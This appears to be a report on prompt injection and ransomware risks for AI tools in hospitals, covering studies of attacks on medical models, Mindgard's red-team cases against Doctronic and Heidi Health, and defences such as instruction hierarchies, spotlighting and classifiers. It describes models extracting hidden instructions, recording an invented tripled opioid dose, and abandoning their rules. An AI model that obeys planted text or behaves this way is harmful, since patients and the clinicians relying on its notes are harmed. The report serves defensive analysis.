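| Lee and colleagues, follow-up | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Patient's message | 14 of 15 attacks succeeded |
| Lee, Jang and Choi | 13 open-weight models, including Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and MedGemma | Retrieved document | Severe harm in 1.6–64.1% of cases |
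| Kearns | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three small OpenAI models (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano) | Knowledge base; patient data fields | 31% and 42% of attacks succeeded |
| Sakib and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, Llama 3.3 70B | Patient record | 21.7–60.9% of attacks succeeded |
| Hauke and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Discharge letter | Promoted drug recommended in 35 and 50 of 50 cases |

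None of these studies tested the attacks on the flagship models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell in late 2026. The 15 attempts in October 2025 come closest, but they covered only one scenario. Lee and colleagues chose small models because healthcare organisations with limited resources often use them, so the older results still matter to some buyers. A hospital choosing a current product would have to test it, because its rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

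### Doctronic

Doctronic is an American company whose public chatbot gives medical advice and can refer users to a human doctor. It also runs a pilot in Utah that lets AI renew certain prescriptions without a doctor's direct approval. In March 2026, Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, published *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, which reports an attack on the public chatbot.

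A tester got Doctronic's chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, then gave it an invented regulator's bulletin that tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin. Posing as a patient with back pain, the tester asked only for the standard dose. The chatbot wrote the tripled dose as its recommendation in the note that Doctronic sends to the doctor before a video consultation, so the doctor could not see that the dose came from the patient.

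Doctronic also saved the note and added it to the chatbot's instructions in later conversations. A user could delete the original chat and start a new one in which the false dose was already part of the medical history.

This was direct injection, so a stranger could not do it by sending something to the victim, although Mindgard points out that someone could prepare a conversation for another member of their household. Mindgard did not request any prescriptions or test whether a doctor would have accepted the dose.

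Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, replied that physicians nationwide review prescriptions before authorising them, and that all the company's programmes exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Pavelle said the Utah version works differently. He said it takes the medication from the patient's records, can only renew what a doctor has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. Utah's AI office said Mindgard's findings did not apply to the pilot. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the firm could neither prove nor disprove that another version existed.

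If Pavelle's description is accurate, the Utah system is well protected against a changed dose, since nothing said in the chat can alter the dose. It is less protected against false information about the patient's health. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the 190 drugs in the pilot include blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A patient could fail to mention the ulcer, which requires no prompt injection.

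The reply is weaker for the public chatbot, where the main safeguard is a doctor's review, because the doctor reads the false note before the consultation.

In April Utah's medical licensing board called for a halt to the pilot, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). By July the head of the state's AI office was saying the system had been too cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

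### Heidi Health

Every public emergency department in New Zealand has access to Heidi Health's note-taking tool for consultations. Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules*, also from March 2026, describes how testers got the tool to rewrite its own rules. The tool then suggested diagnoses, which its instructions forbade, and produced dangerous material unrelated to medicine.

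Green reports in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* that Mindgard thinks a technically capable clinician could jailbreak the tool in the same way. Mindgard did not show that a patient could corrupt a note by speaking during the consultation, or that an outsider could reach the tool. The test therefore provides little evidence about attacks on records, but it shows that written rules alone did not keep this tool to its intended task.

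Heidi at first told Mindgard that it did not engage with unsolicited vulnerability reports, but its security team asked for the details the same day. After receiving them, the team said the findings were relevant and new safeguards blocked the attack. It also gave Mindgard a test system. On 1 March, 17 days before publishing, Mindgard confirmed that Heidi had fixed the problems.

### Whether clinician review makes these attacks harmless

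Doctronic's answer about physicians is a common one. If a qualified person checks everything the model writes, a false dose or diagnosis should never reach the patient. The argument needs three things to be true:

1. The error is visible in what the clinician reads.
2. The clinician has time to look for it.
3. The clinician knows better than the model.

**Visibility.** Hauke and colleagues asked two physicians to repeat the AI judge's task on 234 answers. The physicians flagged almost none of the summaries from which an attack had removed the disease. When the attack promoted a drug through an image, they flagged 87% of the answers in its first form and 74% in its second. Most answers in the first form cited an "institutional prescribing note", which made the attack easy to spot. Additions seem easier to catch than omissions, at least when the added text is odd.

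This test was harder than the task a doctor would face at work, where comparing the summary with the original letter would show that the summary had left out a cancer. But the hospital bought the summary tool so that doctors would not have to read the whole letter.

Careful review can use up the time that AI saves. The University of Otago reports that many respondents to a survey on AI note-taking said checking each note reduced the savings and sometimes cancelled them. New Zealand's health minister has promoted Heidi by saying that a doctor using it sees one more patient per shift on average, according to RNZ. If hospitals fill the saved time with extra appointments, doctors can't use it to check notes. According to Doctronic's hidden instructions to its chatbot, doctors were available within 10 to 15 minutes of booking, which Mindgard argues leaves them little time to study the note.

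Even a doctor who has time to check AI-written notes may stop looking for altered ones, because they can be rare. If a doctor signs 20 AI-written notes a day for 220 days a year, and an attacker has altered one note in 10,000, the doctor will see an altered note about once every two years and three months. Finding ordinary mistakes might keep the doctor alert in between, but Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that those can be hard to detect too.

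Most doctors would question advice to give thalidomide to a pregnant woman, because every doctor learns that it is dangerous in pregnancy. But medical training doesn't help them spot a false fact about a particular patient. For example, a surgeon can't tell from general knowledge that a patient's summary has left out a blood thinner.

The clinician who saw the patient can catch errors in an AI-written note much more easily than anyone who reads it later. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then changed to a wrist brace. The AI note recorded the thumb splint as applied. The clinician could correct that in seconds, but a colleague reading the note a month later would have no reason to question it.

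The argument also assumes that a clinician reviews the output. In Utah, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before the AI handles that category alone, and the company then reviews a random 10%, according to Fortune (2026). This sampling might reveal a fault that affects many patients, but a single manipulated renewal would have a 90% chance of escaping review.

Clinician review probably stops many crude attacks, particularly those that recommend something no doctor would accept. It protects much less against a missing diagnosis or a plausible false fact. Hospitals could make review more effective by showing the source of each statement beside the AI's text and by listing any diagnosis or drug in the original letter that the summary leaves out. Ordinary software could compile much of that list without a language model, so a planted instruction could not change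 that part.

These experiments did not measure how many altered notes doctors catch when working at their normal pace with the full record open. A hospital could measure this by putting errors into the summaries of fictional patients and counting how many its doctors correct.

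## Whether embedded AI makes ransomware more likely or more damaging

Ransomware is extortion in which criminals encrypt an organisation's systems, threaten to publish stolen data, or both. Encrypted files are unreadable without a key, which the criminals offer to sell. An attack can make every record in a hospital unavailable at once, whereas a false entry in a record usually harms one patient.

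The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, defines ransomware more narrowly, as malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until someone pays. That would not cover a gang that encrypts nothing but copies a hospital's psychiatric notes and threatens to publish them. The wider definition suits a discussion of AI better, because an attacker who controls an assistant could probably use it to copy records much more easily than to encrypt a server.

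### How an attack unfolds

1. **Entry.** The criminals get into one account or machine, for example through a software flaw, a stolen password, a deceptive email or a supplier's connection.
2. **Gaining privileges.** They look for an account with more rights, ideally an administrator's.
3. **Spreading.** They move from machine to machine until they can reach the important servers, including those that hold backups.
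4. **Taking data.** They copy records they can threaten to publish.
5. **Encrypting.** They encrypt as many systems as possible at about the same time, often after deleting any backups within reach.
6. **Demanding payment.** They ask for money in return for the key, for a promise not to publish, or for both.

Many ransomware attacks stop partway or skip a stage. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year. The organisations stopped 41% of the attacks before any data was encrypted. Criminals encrypted data in 56% of the attacks and also stole it in 16%. In only 2% did they extort the victim without encrypting data.

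### Attacks on healthcare

The FBI received 460 ransomware complaints from healthcare in 2025, more than from any other critical sector. John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, mainly blames Russian-speaking gangs (quoted in AHA, 2026). He thinks they choose hospitals because delays to care endanger patients, which increases the pressure to pay.

Critical manufacturing had 258 ransomware incidents in 2024, more than healthcare, according to the American Hospital Association. Ransomware complaints from healthcare rose by more than three quarters in a year, while those from all victims rose by 14%. Better reporting may explain some of the difference.

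Victims reported $32 million in ransomware losses to the FBI, or about $9,000 per complaint, but that total usually leaves out lost business, staff time and equipment. The organisations in Sophos' survey spent an average of $1.7 million on recovery, not counting any ransom. *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average* (Diaz, 2026) reports IBM's estimate for healthcare breaches of every kind.

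Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and investigators. It covers 1,492 healthcare incidents, 1,438 of them confirmed breaches. For *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2025* (2025), Sophos asked 292 healthcare providers how criminals got in.

| Dataset | Software flaws | Phishing or malicious email | Stolen passwords |
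|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, healthcare breaches | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| Verizon, breaches in all industries | 31% | 16% | 13% |
| Sophos, healthcare ransomware, 2025 | 33% | 22% (malicious email only) | 18% |
| Sophos, ransomware in all industries, 2026 | 18% | 50% | 23% |

Verizon's figures cover all breaches, and ransomware featured in 48% of those across all industries. Verizon found that software flaws had become the most common way for attackers to get in, but Sophos found that their share had fallen from 32% to 18% in a year. Sophos relies on accounts from victims' managers, who may not know what happened.

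For hospitals, both companies' figures point to familiar problems that don't depend on the victim using AI. Suppliers or their software played a part in 32% of the healthcare breaches in Verizon's data. Across all industries, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the security flaws that the American government lists as known to be exploited, and the median fix took 43 days.

### Four claims about AI and ransomware

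People who say that AI increases the threat of ransomware may mean any of four things:

- An attacker could use a hospital's assistant as a way in.
- An intruder who is already inside could use the assistant to find data and passwords faster.
- The assistant or its supplier could go down, leaving the hospital without a system it relies on.
- Criminals could use AI themselves to prepare and carry out attacks.

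The claim with the most direct evidence is that criminals' own use of AI raises the risk of ransomware. That risk rises even for a hospital that has banned language models, so it is not a reason to avoid embedding them.

### Criminals' own use of AI

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks, and 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software. Only 6.5% used it to spread through a network after breaking in. But the share of accounts that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

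More recent cases involve AI at later stages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated part of the attack. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and put it on a public website to force a payment. In another case, attackers used AI agents for nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

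Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they don't show what a typical attack looks like. In Verizon's broader findings, fewer than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted malicious software involved rare techniques, so AI mostly helped criminals do what other criminals already did. However, some of Verizon's material on AI came from Anthropic, so the two reports aren't fully independent. Anthropic also can't see what criminals do with models they run on their own machines.

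The most important change for hospitals may be faster attacks. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A hospital that reviews security alerts the next morning would be too late to stop such an attack. Sophos warns that AI's growing ability to find software flaws may lead to more ransomware attacks that exploit them.

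### The argument that embedding AI raises exposure

Lewis (2026), in *AI is on both sides of the firewall*, warns that AI exposes hospitals to intrusions and data risks, and stresses the need for strict authorisation. The general argument has three premises:

1. Ransomware criminals need access, credentials and leverage over their victim.
2. An assistant holds login rights and can search everything its user can open.
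3. Text from outside, or a stolen account, can steer the assistant.

If these premises are true, a hospital that embeds an assistant gives criminals another way to get what they need. The premises are well supported. In Sophos' survey, 79% of attacks began with criminals stealing credentials or using ones they already had. The referral assistant searches records under the clerk's login, and EchoLeak showed that a single email could steer a commercial assistant. But the argument doesn't establish how much criminals gain, which depends mainly on the assistant's tools.

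An instruction planted in a letter could make the referral assistant email hospital staff from the referral office's own mailbox and ask for their passwords. Staff would be more likely to trust that message than one from a stranger. The criminals would then have a foothold, but they would still have to gain privileges and spread through the network themselves. The assistant couldn't be made to encrypt a server, because it can't install or run programs.

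An assistant on the IT help desk could be far more dangerous if it could reset passwords or run programs on staff computers, because one planted support request might take an attacker through the first two stages. A hospital that asks only whether it "uses AI" will miss this difference.

Criminals who only want to steal data could skip most of the stages. If someone had used EchoLeak to steal a hospital's records for ransom, they would have needed only to send the email to break in. They could have taken only what was in the assistant's context at the time, which gives less leverage than a copy of the whole database. But a few patients' psychiatric notes might be enough to get a hospital to pay.

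**An AI assistant can help an intruder find valuable information.** A criminal who has stolen a clerk's password would otherwise have to search folders and mailboxes by guessing useful words, but can ask the assistant in plain language for the most sensitive files, the names of the IT administrators, or the hospital's insurance cover against cyberattacks. Financial information is useful because criminals seem to adjust their demands to what the victim can afford. In Sophos' survey, the median demand was $140,000 for organisations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion.

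In this example, the assistant lets the criminal work faster but doesn't provide extra access, because the clerk's password already opened those files. It would provide extra access only if it worked through a service account with broader rights than the clerk's. Requests to the assistant may also help the hospital detect the intruder. A referral clerk has no reason to ask about cyber insurance, so a hospital that logs these requests could raise an alarm when a clerk's account asks about it.

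Embedding AI also creates a new kind of credential to steal. Software connects to a supplier's model using an API key, a long password for programs. ShinyHunters affiliates stole several such keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a hospital's key is stolen, the hospital could be billed for the AI used to attack someone else.

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) modelled how such weaknesses combine. They diagrammed the steps an attacker would need to take against a healthcare assistant to interfere with treatment, leak records or make the system unavailable, and scored how easy each step would be. Conventional hacking and prompt injection often went through the same few weak points, such as login checks and the software that coordinates the assistant's tools. In a simplified example, the attacker had to be a user of the assistant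 or intercept its traffic before injecting any text. The scores are estimates for a modelled system, so a hospital can use them to help decide where to put defences, but not to predict how often attacks will happen.

### Objections to the argument

Intruders rarely need new methods. They get in through stolen passwords, unpatched systems and suppliers, so a hospital that buys a prompt injection filter while leaving a known flaw open for 43 days has its priorities wrong. But AI assistants can still add risk, because they can make an ordinary stolen password more useful to a criminal. The more an account can do through AI, the more it matters that the hospital protects the login.

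Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code, is part of that protection but isn't sufficient. Sophos reports that 97% of the organisations that criminals entered with stolen credentials had it in some form, though perhaps not on every system.

Another objection is that demonstrations don't show how common real attacks are. Researchers can show that an assistant is vulnerable, and FrontierBreach, whose tests include ransomware goals, can measure how often attacks on a model succeed, but neither result shows how many criminals will attempt one.

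**No publicly confirmed ransomware attack appears to have begun with prompt injection.** In one report, Anthropic lists injection against two AI programs, LiteLLM and OpenClaw, among the methods opportunistic attackers use. However, most of the confirmed breaches by one ShinyHunters affiliate in that report began with stolen credentials.

The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but the statistics would be unlikely to reveal a small number of them. Sophos' list of root causes has no category for AI, so a victim would probably report a planted email as "malicious email". Verizon's three main entry routes account for only 45% of healthcare breaches, and the other 55% involved other or unidentified routes. Its data also stop in November 2025, when fewer hospitals had agents. If assistants had played a part in 46 of the 460 healthcare complaints to the FBI, those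 cases would not stand out in a total that had just risen by more than 200.

Defenders can use AI too. *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, plans guides to help healthcare organisations defend against the most powerful models and use them. AI that finds unpatched systems or detects unusual logins could prevent far more attacks than a referral assistant would enable. But a hospital can have that protection without letting a separate referral assistant read letters from strangers and send email. The protection is a reason to buy defensive AI, but it doesn't make the referral assistant any safer.

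An assistant that reads incoming letters in an isolated system might reduce the risk from malicious email, because clerks would open fewer attachments. Half the attacks in Sophos' 2026 survey began with phishing or malicious email. None of these datasets measures whether assistants reduce such attacks.

Embedding an AI assistant that can use ordinary office tools probably raises the chance of a ransomware attack only slightly, because criminals already have easier ways in. It could add more to the damage, by helping an intruder find sensitive data and by becoming another system the hospital can't easily do without. An assistant with administrative powers over passwords or computers is a much larger risk.

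### Deaths during ransomware attacks

The best evidence of harm to patients comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which combined a list of ransomware attacks on American hospitals with claims to Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. In-hospital deaths rose by 34–38% among patients already admitted when an attack began, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

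*Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier manuscript by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, explains the method. It covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers compared patients in hospital on the day of an attack with patients who had left in the previous five weeks. Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the harm. To correct for this, they measured the same difference at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted it.

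The result depended on which hospitals were used for comparison. Relative to other hospitals in the same state, the estimated rise in the death rate was 0.77 percentage points (20.7%), or roughly one extra death for every 130 patients already admitted. If attacks had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. Relative to hospitals that criminals attacked later, the estimated rise was 1.2 points (36.0%), or roughly one extra death for every 83 patients already admitted.

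Several of the manuscript's other findings fit the idea that losing computers causes the harm. The increase was larger, at 35.9–55.3%, in attacks that forced hospitals to divert ambulances or delay scheduled care. Outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44.1% in the first week, probably because doctors couldn't order or view scans normally. In-hospital deaths among Black patients rose by 61.8–73.0%, which the researchers connect to earlier evidence that disadvantaged patients suffer most when hospitals are under strain.

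However, McGlave and colleagues found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some very ill patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after leaving, in which case the headline figure overstates the number of lives lost. The data include only Medicare patients, and the attacks all took place before hospitals had today's AI tools. Ransomware very probably kills patients, but the number is uncertain.

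### When a supplier goes down

A hospital can lose a vital service even if nobody breaks into its own network. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which ran blood tests for several large London hospitals, and doctors had to wait longer than normal for most test results. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. Hospitals also needed extra type O blood, which is safest to give when staff can't quickly match a patient's blood type. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result was among the factors that contributed to one patient's death.

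In February 2024, attackers broke into Change Healthcare, an American company that passes insurance claims and payments between hospitals and insurers. They used a stolen password on a remote-access system that lacked multi-factor authentication. Hospitals across the country could not get paid normally for care they had already given. The attack also exposed the records of 190 million Americans, according to the American Hospital Association.

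Neither attack involved language models, but AI suppliers could become similar points of failure. Many hospitals buy their AI from the same few companies, so one attack could stop note-taking, message drafting and referral handling at hundreds of hospitals. If the supplier also holds the login credentials for its customers' connectors, the attackers might get into the hospitals' systems as well. In a similar attack on ordinary business software, ShinyHunters affiliates took data from about 200 customers of one provider.

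For now, losing an AI supplier would usually be much less serious than losing a pathology laboratory. Doctors can type their own notes if a note-taking tool fails, but they can't find out a patient's potassium level without a test. The danger grows if a hospital gives AI work that nobody else is ready to do. A faulty update or an unpaid bill could also shut down an AI tool without any attack.

### Backups, separate networks and paper

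The FBI recommends keeping backups offline or at another site, in a form that nobody can change or delete. Backups that are always connected to the hospital's network offer little protection, because an intruder with administrator rights can encrypt them too. In Sophos' survey, 66% of organisations whose data criminals had encrypted used backups to recover it and 48% paid to get data back, including some that did both.

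Restoring a hospital's systems takes time even if the backups are perfect. Copying 200 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes nearly two days at full speed, and staff must first make sure the intruder has gone. A hospital therefore needs to decide in advance which systems to restore first. Backups also can't help with stolen data, because the criminals still have their copy.

An embedded assistant complicates recovery a little. The hospital needs copies of the assistant's instructions, settings and connectors, or staff will have to rebuild them from what they remember. If an attacker planted text in the assistant's saved memory before the backup, restoring that backup will bring the planted text back. Restoring the assistant last, with an empty memory and new credentials, would be safer.

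Network separation, which the FBI also recommends, limits how far an intruder can spread. The hospital divides its network into parts and allows only necessary traffic between them. If criminals take over a computer in the referral office, they shouldn't be able to reach the intensive care monitors. Separation is particularly important for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power switches, because a failure there can stop ventilation or the water supply.

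Connectors can weaken this separation. The referral assistant links the mailbox, patient records and clinic diaries, which a cautious hospital might otherwise keep apart. Malicious software can't travel through a tool that only books appointments, but a criminal who steals the connectors' credentials may be able to use them in other ways. The hospital should include connectors on its network map and be able to switch them all off at once. Tighter limits on an agent's rights would reduce the damage further.

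Paper procedures let staff treat patients while the computers are down. A hospital can regularly print each ward's medication and allergy lists, or save them on a computer that doesn't depend on the network. Staff need paper forms for prescriptions and tests, telephone numbers for the laboratory, and someone to carry results. They also need a plan for entering everything into the electronic record later, since a dose recorded only on paper may be missed or given twice.

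These procedures work only if people have practised them. A nurse who first sees the paper drug chart during an attack will be slow and may make mistakes. Riggi advises hospitals to prepare on the assumption that they will be attacked.

### What happens when staff depend on AI

Electronic records have already made paper procedures harder to use, because many younger clinicians have never worked without a computer. AI may make this worse by taking over judgments as well as record-keeping. A clerk who has only ever approved an assistant's sorting of referrals may not know that certain symptoms can't wait, as she would after ten years of sorting by hand. If the sorting rules exist only in the assistant's instructions, she can't look them up during an outage either.

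Staffing may be the bigger problem. Suppose the fictional referral office receives 300 letters a day, and each takes a clerk 12 minutes without the assistant and 3 minutes with it. The office once needed eight clerks working seven and a half hours a day, but now needs only two. If the assistant goes down, those two clerks can handle 75 letters a day, and the backlog grows by 225 a day. After three working weeks, 3,375 patients, some of whom may have cancer, are waiting for someone to read their letters.

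Doctors could face the same difficulty. If a hospital uses the time saved by AI note-taking software to schedule an extra patient per shift, the doctor still has to see that patient when the software stops working, and also has to write all the notes by hand.

*Hacked to Pieces?* can't show how large this effect is, because its data end in 2021. A hospital could reduce its dependence on the assistant by keeping the sorting rules on paper, having clerks handle a few referrals themselves every week, and arranging for former referral staff to return in an emergency. Each measure gives up some of the savings that justified buying the assistant. To test whether the measures are enough, the hospital could switch the assistant off for a day without warning the office, keep a standby team ready for urgent cases, and count the letters still unread at five o'clock.

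## How well models and filters resist injection

The referral assistant would be much safer if it recognised and ignored planted instructions. Developers train models to do this and add software that marks or screens untrusted text. The newest models resist many attacks that fooled earlier ones, but no defence stops every attack. Published success rates depend heavily on how hard the testers tried.

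### Ranking instructions by source

An operating system lets some programs change anything on a computer and restricts the rest. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, argued that language models lacked such levels of privilege and treated every instruction as if it had the highest. It proposed training models to follow the more privileged source when two instructions conflict. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's current order of priority: rules for the whole system, then the developer's instructions, the user's requests and finally whatever tools return. A referral letter reaches the assistant through a tool, so if the letter contains an instruction to cancel a clinic that conflicts with the clerk's request, the assistant should follow the clerk.

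The ranking fails if outside text gets too high a rank. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that training makes a model give more weight to anything labelled as privileged, so an attacker who can forge the label can get that weight for their own text. OpenAI demonstrated something similar with GPT-Red, a model it trained to write attacks. GPT-Red sent false details to an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, in a message marked as coming from a trusted administrator. The agent cut an item's price to 50 cents.

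A hospital also has more kinds of sources than most rankings can distinguish. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on five levels and notes that earlier published methods stopped at three or four. In the referral office, a laboratory result, an outside doctor's letter and a patient's message may all arrive as tool results with the same rank, although the hospital has good reason to trust the laboratory most. The ranking also settles only conflicts between instructions, and the model may find no conflict if a letter contains a request that nobody has forbidden.

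### Training on attacks

Developers also show a model many attacks during training and reward it for ignoring them and finishing its original task. The model may learn to resist only those attacks. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

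OpenAI tried to get more variety by training an attacking model and several defending models together:

1. The training software picks an ordinary task and a place where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email.
2. The attacker receives a goal, such as obtaining private data. It writes an attack, tries it on a defender and revises it.
3. The attacker earns a reward if its final attack works. The defender earns one if it resists and completes the task.
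4. The software adjusts both models and starts again with another task.

In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow kind of attack, so OpenAI used many defenders. It then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's weaker attacks and kept the stronger ones for testing. In one exercise, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-5.6 did worse on the attacks and tasks kept out of training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

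### Marking untrusted text

Microsoft's *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) proposed spotlighting, which changes untrusted text so that a model can tell where it came from. The software can put markers around the text, insert a marker throughout it, or convert it into a code that the model can still read. The developer then instructs the model to treat this text only as information. Spotlighting works with an ordinary model, unlike ASIDE, which changes how the model represents each token.

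Google tested a defence that inserted a special token every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that this worked mainly by breaking up the words of an attack, so the model was less likely to recognise them as an instruction. This protection is much weaker than it would be if the model could identify the text as coming from a stranger. An attacker may be able to find wording that still works despite the breaks, and Google expected the method to work less well in some languages.

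### Screening with classifiers

A classifier can screen text before the model reads it, or check an answer or action before it takes effect. Anthropic uses classifiers that look for hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons on web pages, and that change Claude's behaviour when they detect an attack. Anthropic reports that in its browser tests, an attacker with 100 attempts in each environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Suppliers often combine methods. Microsoft, for example, uses spotlighting with stricter instructions and classifiers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

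EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier because the email looked like an ordinary business message. A stricter classifier would catch more attacks of this kind but also stop more genuine letters. Suppose the referral office receives 75,000 letters a year, five of which contain an attack, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. Clerks would check about 750 harmless letters, or 150 for every attack. Three false alarms per working day is manageable, but clerks who have never seen a real attack may start approving flagged letters without reading them.

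Anthropic faced this trade-off with Claude Opus 4.6. Its updated safeguards produced 15 times fewer false alarms in real use than the previous ones. In browser tests of 389 scenarios, though, attacks succeeded in three scenarios (0.77%) with the updated safeguards and one (0.26%) with the previous ones. That difference is too small to prove that the updated safeguards were weaker.

Output filtering can work very well when the information to block is known in advance. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports attack campaigns of 500 rounds in which the attacker, acting as the user, tried to make a model disclose protected information. The strongest defences that relied on the model lasted 247 to 277 rounds before failing. Output filtering allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The referral office could not expect the same result for its diary, because a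 wrong appointment is harder for a filter to recognise than a known secret.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Fixed tests use attacks written in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that fixed tests make defences look stronger than they are. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against injection or jailbreaking. Developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

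The researchers attacked the defences in four ways. They calculated which changes to the text would move the model towards the attacker's goal, trained a model to write attacks, repeatedly altered the most promising attempts, and held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time.

Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but it let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. The attack success rate against a version of SecAlign, the model that researchers had trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks got past three of four classifiers more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Another defence ran each task twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, to see whether the outside text alone would trigger the same actions. It failed 76% of the time against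 attackers who did not know how it worked and 95% of the time against those who did.

These percentages don't predict how often a letter to a hospital would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their automated attack on the classifiers had access to each classifier's confidence scores. Someone who sends a letter gets no such feedback. But the results show that a hospital can learn very little from a supplier's near-zero score on a fixed test.

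In August 2026, Anthropic had an outside firm test a safety setting in Claude Code, its programming assistant. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger then built a targeted attack that worked roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample, according to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026).

### What a success rate depends on

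Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how much one model's results can vary. Anthropic tested it with Shade, an adaptive attack tool made by the security company Gray Swan. In the coding test, the model worked on software. In the graphical test, it operated a computer through the screen, as a person would. These are the results with the model's extended reasoning switched on:

| Task | Added safeguards | Success at one attempt | Success within 200 attempts |
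|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Coding | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Graphical | No | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical | Yes | 9.7% | 57.1% |

The last column shows the share of goals that the attacker reached at least once. The graphical percentages all fit a test with 14 goals, so the attacker probably reached 11 without safeguards and 8 with them. The coding test seems to have had 40 goals. If so, its 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, because at that rate the attacker would fail on all 40 goals about one time in 20.

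Anthropic points out that the graphical test used a strong attacker, a simplified task and an injection the model could always find, so rates in real use would probably be lower. Neither test closely resembles a referral assistant that calls a booking tool. According to VentureBeat, neither OpenAI nor Google was publishing results by type of task or number of attempts in February, so buyers could not make the same comparison for those companies' models.

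Testers also define a successful attack differently. Tests that count only harmful actions usually produce lower success rates than tests that count any unwanted action, because the model may refuse harmful requests whatever their source. Some tests require the attack to stay hidden from the user.

### Results from March to November 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a public competition run by Gray Swan and sponsored by AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and usually also leave no sign of it in the model's answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had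 to cause, so their task was easier than attacking a stranger's assistant.

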